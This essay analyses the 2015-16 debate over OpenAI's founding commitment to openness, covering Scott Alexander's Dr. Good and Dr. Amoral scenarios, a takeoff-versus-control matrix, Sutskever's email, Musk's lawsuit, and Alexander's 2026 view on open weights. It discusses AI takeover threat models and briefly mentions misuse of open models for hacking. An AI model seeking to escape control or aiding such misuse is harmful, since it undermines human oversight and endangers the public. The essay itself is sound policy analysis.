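The premise that most people mean well is the easiest to accept, but by itself it gives little support to the case for open AI. If 999 of every 1,000 users mean well, an AI with a hundred million users still has 100,000 who do not. The majority can probably cope if these people commit fraud, because fraud takes time and others can repair much of the damage. But the size of the majority makes no difference if one of them can release a devastating microorganism.

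Altman claimed only that many AIs would be safer than one, so a critic can't refute him just by showing that many AIs could cause a disaster. But he compared a fairly good version of a world with many AIs to the worst version of a world with one. Without OpenAI, a more likely outcome was that a few large companies would have somewhat better AI than everyone else. One AI could get a billion times ahead only by improving extremely fast, and then published research might not have helped anyone keep up with it.

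### Alexander's careless developer

Alexander's reply of 17 December begins with an alternative history. In the 1920s, powerful people fear that the scarcity of uranium will let one country rule the world with the atomic bomb. They develop a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, without uranium. It usually blows up a hemisphere unless the builder gets it exactly right. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The story shows how preventing a monopoly can make accidents much more likely, though it assumes that AI is as accident-prone as the bomb.

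Alexander thought that Levy and the founders talked about who would "use" a superintelligent AI "as if it were a microwave". If Dr. Evil could make such a machine obey him, Alexander would "declare victory", because he had hardly dared to hope that anybody would control the first one. This dismisses the political problem too quickly, since an obedient AI in Dr. Evil's hands would leave that problem as bad as it could be. But Alexander's concern about control explains why he replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

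Suppose Dr. Good discovers the basic principles of AI in year five and then needs two years for safety work. Dr. Amoral would discover the principles independently in year eight and do no safety work. If both keep their research secret, Dr. Good finishes in year seven, a year before Dr. Amoral. If Dr. Good publishes the principles in year five, Dr. Amoral can download them and finish almost immediately.

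The result depends on Dr. Good's three-year lead. With a one-year lead, Dr. Amoral would win the race in year six even without publication, and publication would bring the disaster forward by a year. The founders did not think a careful developer was ahead. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On launch day Musk told the new staff that other organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Alexander, who had not seen these emails, wrote that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who could find no safer way to compete.

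The blogger Ben Hoffman later argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that Google-owned DeepMind had a comfortable lead until OpenAI promoted competition, which gave both laboratories a reason to rush their safety work. By this argument, whether OpenAI made things worse depends on how DeepMind would have used its lead. Musk had no confidence in DeepMind, and in February 2016 he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

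### Four possible worlds

Alexander also gave reasons to expect a fast takeoff. He estimated that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach humans with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of animal intelligence with modern humans at 100, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and *Homo erectus* at 99.9. He thought an AI might be as smart as a cow on 1 January and be building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In that case there would be no time to give everyone an AI, or to find out whether a system that was safe at the level of a cow would stay safe. The scale shows how much can depend on a small difference in intelligence, but not how long engineers would need to produce that difference.

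His argument distinguishes worlds by the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of control, which gives four combinations.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps. Many similar AIs exist, and no owner can gain too much power from having the only one. | Alexander does not discuss this case separately. People have time to correct mistakes, but careless developers can use every published advance at once. |
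| **Fast takeoff** | Openness is dangerous. Dr. Evil can use the research to overpower a government before it reacts. | Openness is most dangerous. Dr. Amoral can release an AI that nobody controls. |

In the copy of *Should AI Be Open?* on the Future of Life Institute's website, Alexander wrote that he thought takeoff would be fast and control difficult. In the version on his own blog, he only asked what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy.

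OpenAI's founders needed to show that takeoff would be slow and control easy, or that AIs could restrain one another even if takeoff was fast and control hard. Altman answered Levy with an analogy to human society, but people are roughly equal in ability and can't copy themselves. Alexander needed to show that secrecy would leave a careful developer in the lead, but he only hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join that developer, whom he called Dr. Good.

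He also had to show that concentrated AI was the smaller danger, and he argued this with a dilemma. If a company gained power slowly, the government would notice and break it up or regulate it, probably by the time the company was a quarter as powerful as the state. If it gained power too quickly for that, takeoff was fast and openness would only help Dr. Evil. This is a good reply to people who fear a company like the Microsoft of the 1990s, but it doesn't cover a government that uses AI against its own citizens, or officials who help a company do so. He also treated even a world takeover by Google as a minor evil next to extinction, but that comparison is fair only if openness makes extinction much more likely.

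Events since 2015 have been closest to the combination Alexander skipped. AI has taken years to cross the range he thought it might cross in a month, and he wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knows how to align it, which means making it reliably want what people want.

### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to three of his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in less than an hour.

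Sutskever did not dispute Alexander's reasoning. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, assuming a hard takeoff and that making an AI safe takes extra work. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it approached that point. He took the company's name to mean that people would share in the benefits of finished AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

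OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's conclusion and Musk's reply in its March 2024 response to Musk's lawsuit. Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the sentence about a hard takeoff the next day.

In the email, Sutskever gave up the argument Altman had made to Levy a few weeks earlier, that other AIs would hold the strongest one in check. If people receive the benefits of AI but not the science, they are OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI can switch off those other AIs. Sutskever favored openness in the meantime because it attracted good researchers, not because it would maintain a balance of power.

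His timing also fits badly with his premise of a hard takeoff, which gives little warning. A laboratory that plans to close as it gets near may close too late, and it can't take back what it has already published. The plan would work better in a slower takeoff, where researchers could see the danger approaching.

OpenAI's founders had considered limits on openness before the launch. On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The launch announcement's promise of wide distribution, as quoted in MIT Technology Review, also ended with the word "safely". Alexander left that word out when he quoted the promise. At the end of his essay, he hoped that OpenAI had a process for deciding what not to share too quickly.

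By March 2016 OpenAI was willing to say some of this in public. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted answers for a fact checker at *Wired* and showed them to Musk. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He also repeated Altman's argument that many agents could keep a bad actor in check, and made explicit the condition that they have "about the same capabilities". He did not explain how their capabilities would stay similar if OpenAI stopped sharing.

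The gap between these statements and the Levy interview later mattered in court. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's "Yup" supports Savitt's claim, though people who had read only the interview had good reason to expect more. The jury found against Musk in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

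### What the founders had read

Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he posted on his blog in 2015 before OpenAI existed, he called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or be so gradual that people barely noticed, and that researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

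The second part, reprinted with the first in the later post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, proposed regulation. Altman wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do, but did not think they should have to disclose their methods. This position on disclosure is closer to Kokotajlo's in 2025 than to what Altman told Levy later in 2015. Altman also thought that what happened with the first superhuman AI would be very important. He wanted a rule that this AI, which might be able to make itself a singleton, should detect others under development but do nothing about them.

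Altman thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading drafts. He later said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, saying in the same tweet that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

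In testimony in 2026, Musk also traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). He said this more than ten years afterwards, in a lawsuit he had brought himself, but his emails from the time show the same distrust of Google.

The founders took from Bostrom the danger that one AI might get far ahead of everything else. They seem to have made little use of his reasons for thinking that a singleton might be good or that many AIs might fail to restrain one another. Their own plan also began with one project winning. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that they "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed future "that seems the safest". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide in unclear cases how the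 technology should serve the world. Power would therefore spread widely only after a very small group had held it and chosen to give it away.

The best theoretical support for a distributed future came from Hanson, who had argued since 2008 that AI projects would copy one another and stay roughly level even if growth was very fast. His name does not appear in Altman's two posts, the launch announcement, the interview passages Alexander quoted, or the founders' emails from 2015 and 2016 that became public in 2024. Alexander's essay doesn't mention him either.

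Some of the founders may still have read Hanson. Muehlhauser's institute had published the whole debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky two years earlier. A few months after OpenAI's launch, Karnofsky interviewed Hanson about his doubts over a hard takeoff, as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records. People who knew Altman were therefore familiar with Hanson's arguments, but the founders did not use them in their case for openness.

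Hanson's argument would have answered the objection that a fast takeoff must leave one project in charge. It would also have made OpenAI less necessary, since secrets would leak even without a nonprofit to publish them. And it would have been hard to reconcile with the founders' belief that being first was so important. They shared that belief with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which left them without a good reason to think that publication would keep everyone at about the same level.

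### Computing power and Alexander's reassessment

The founders, like their critics, at first thought that progress in AI depended mainly on ideas. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that large computer clusters mattered less than the top people who would supply those ideas. If he was right, a laboratory that published its ideas would give its rivals most of what they needed.

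OpenAI dates its change of view to early 2017, when it realised that building human-level AI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and wanted the laboratory to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Eighteen months earlier, he had argued for secrecy because an unscrupulous rival might have such an advantage.

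Alexander revised his view in *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, a month after OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights. He explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know about computing power, training or scaling (the steady gains from training larger models on more data). They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. It turned out, he wrote, that people can use an open model but not improve it.

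He had come close to the idea of scaling in 2015. He suggested that once researchers could build an AI as smart as a cow, they might reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero. Larger networks did prove far more capable. But a network ten times larger needs at least ten times as much computing to run, and even more to train, so Dr. Amoral would need a great deal of money as well as the plans.

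Alexander is now neutral about open weights. He argues that since even the big companies don't know how to align AI, banning open models would not control the danger. If the companies do learn how, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead of the open ones, which would give people and aligned AIs time to prepare. He worries more about criminals who use open models for hacking or biological weapons. Even so, he would rather save political effort for other causes, because he expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious incident. He admits that waiting for an incident could fail if AI improves so fast that the first attack is a catastrophe.

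Alexander's reassessment answers the worry about a Dr. Amoral who works alone with a downloaded model, but not about one who runs a rich company or a government. OpenAI's original promise would have helped such a rival more than open weights do, because it covered the methods for building the next model as well as the use of the current one. Alexander also understates what users can do with an open model, since he himself points out that anybody can retrain one to hack. Users can't yet afford to train a better model from scratch, but that barrier will weaken if open models become good enough at AI research to find much cheaper ways of training their successors.
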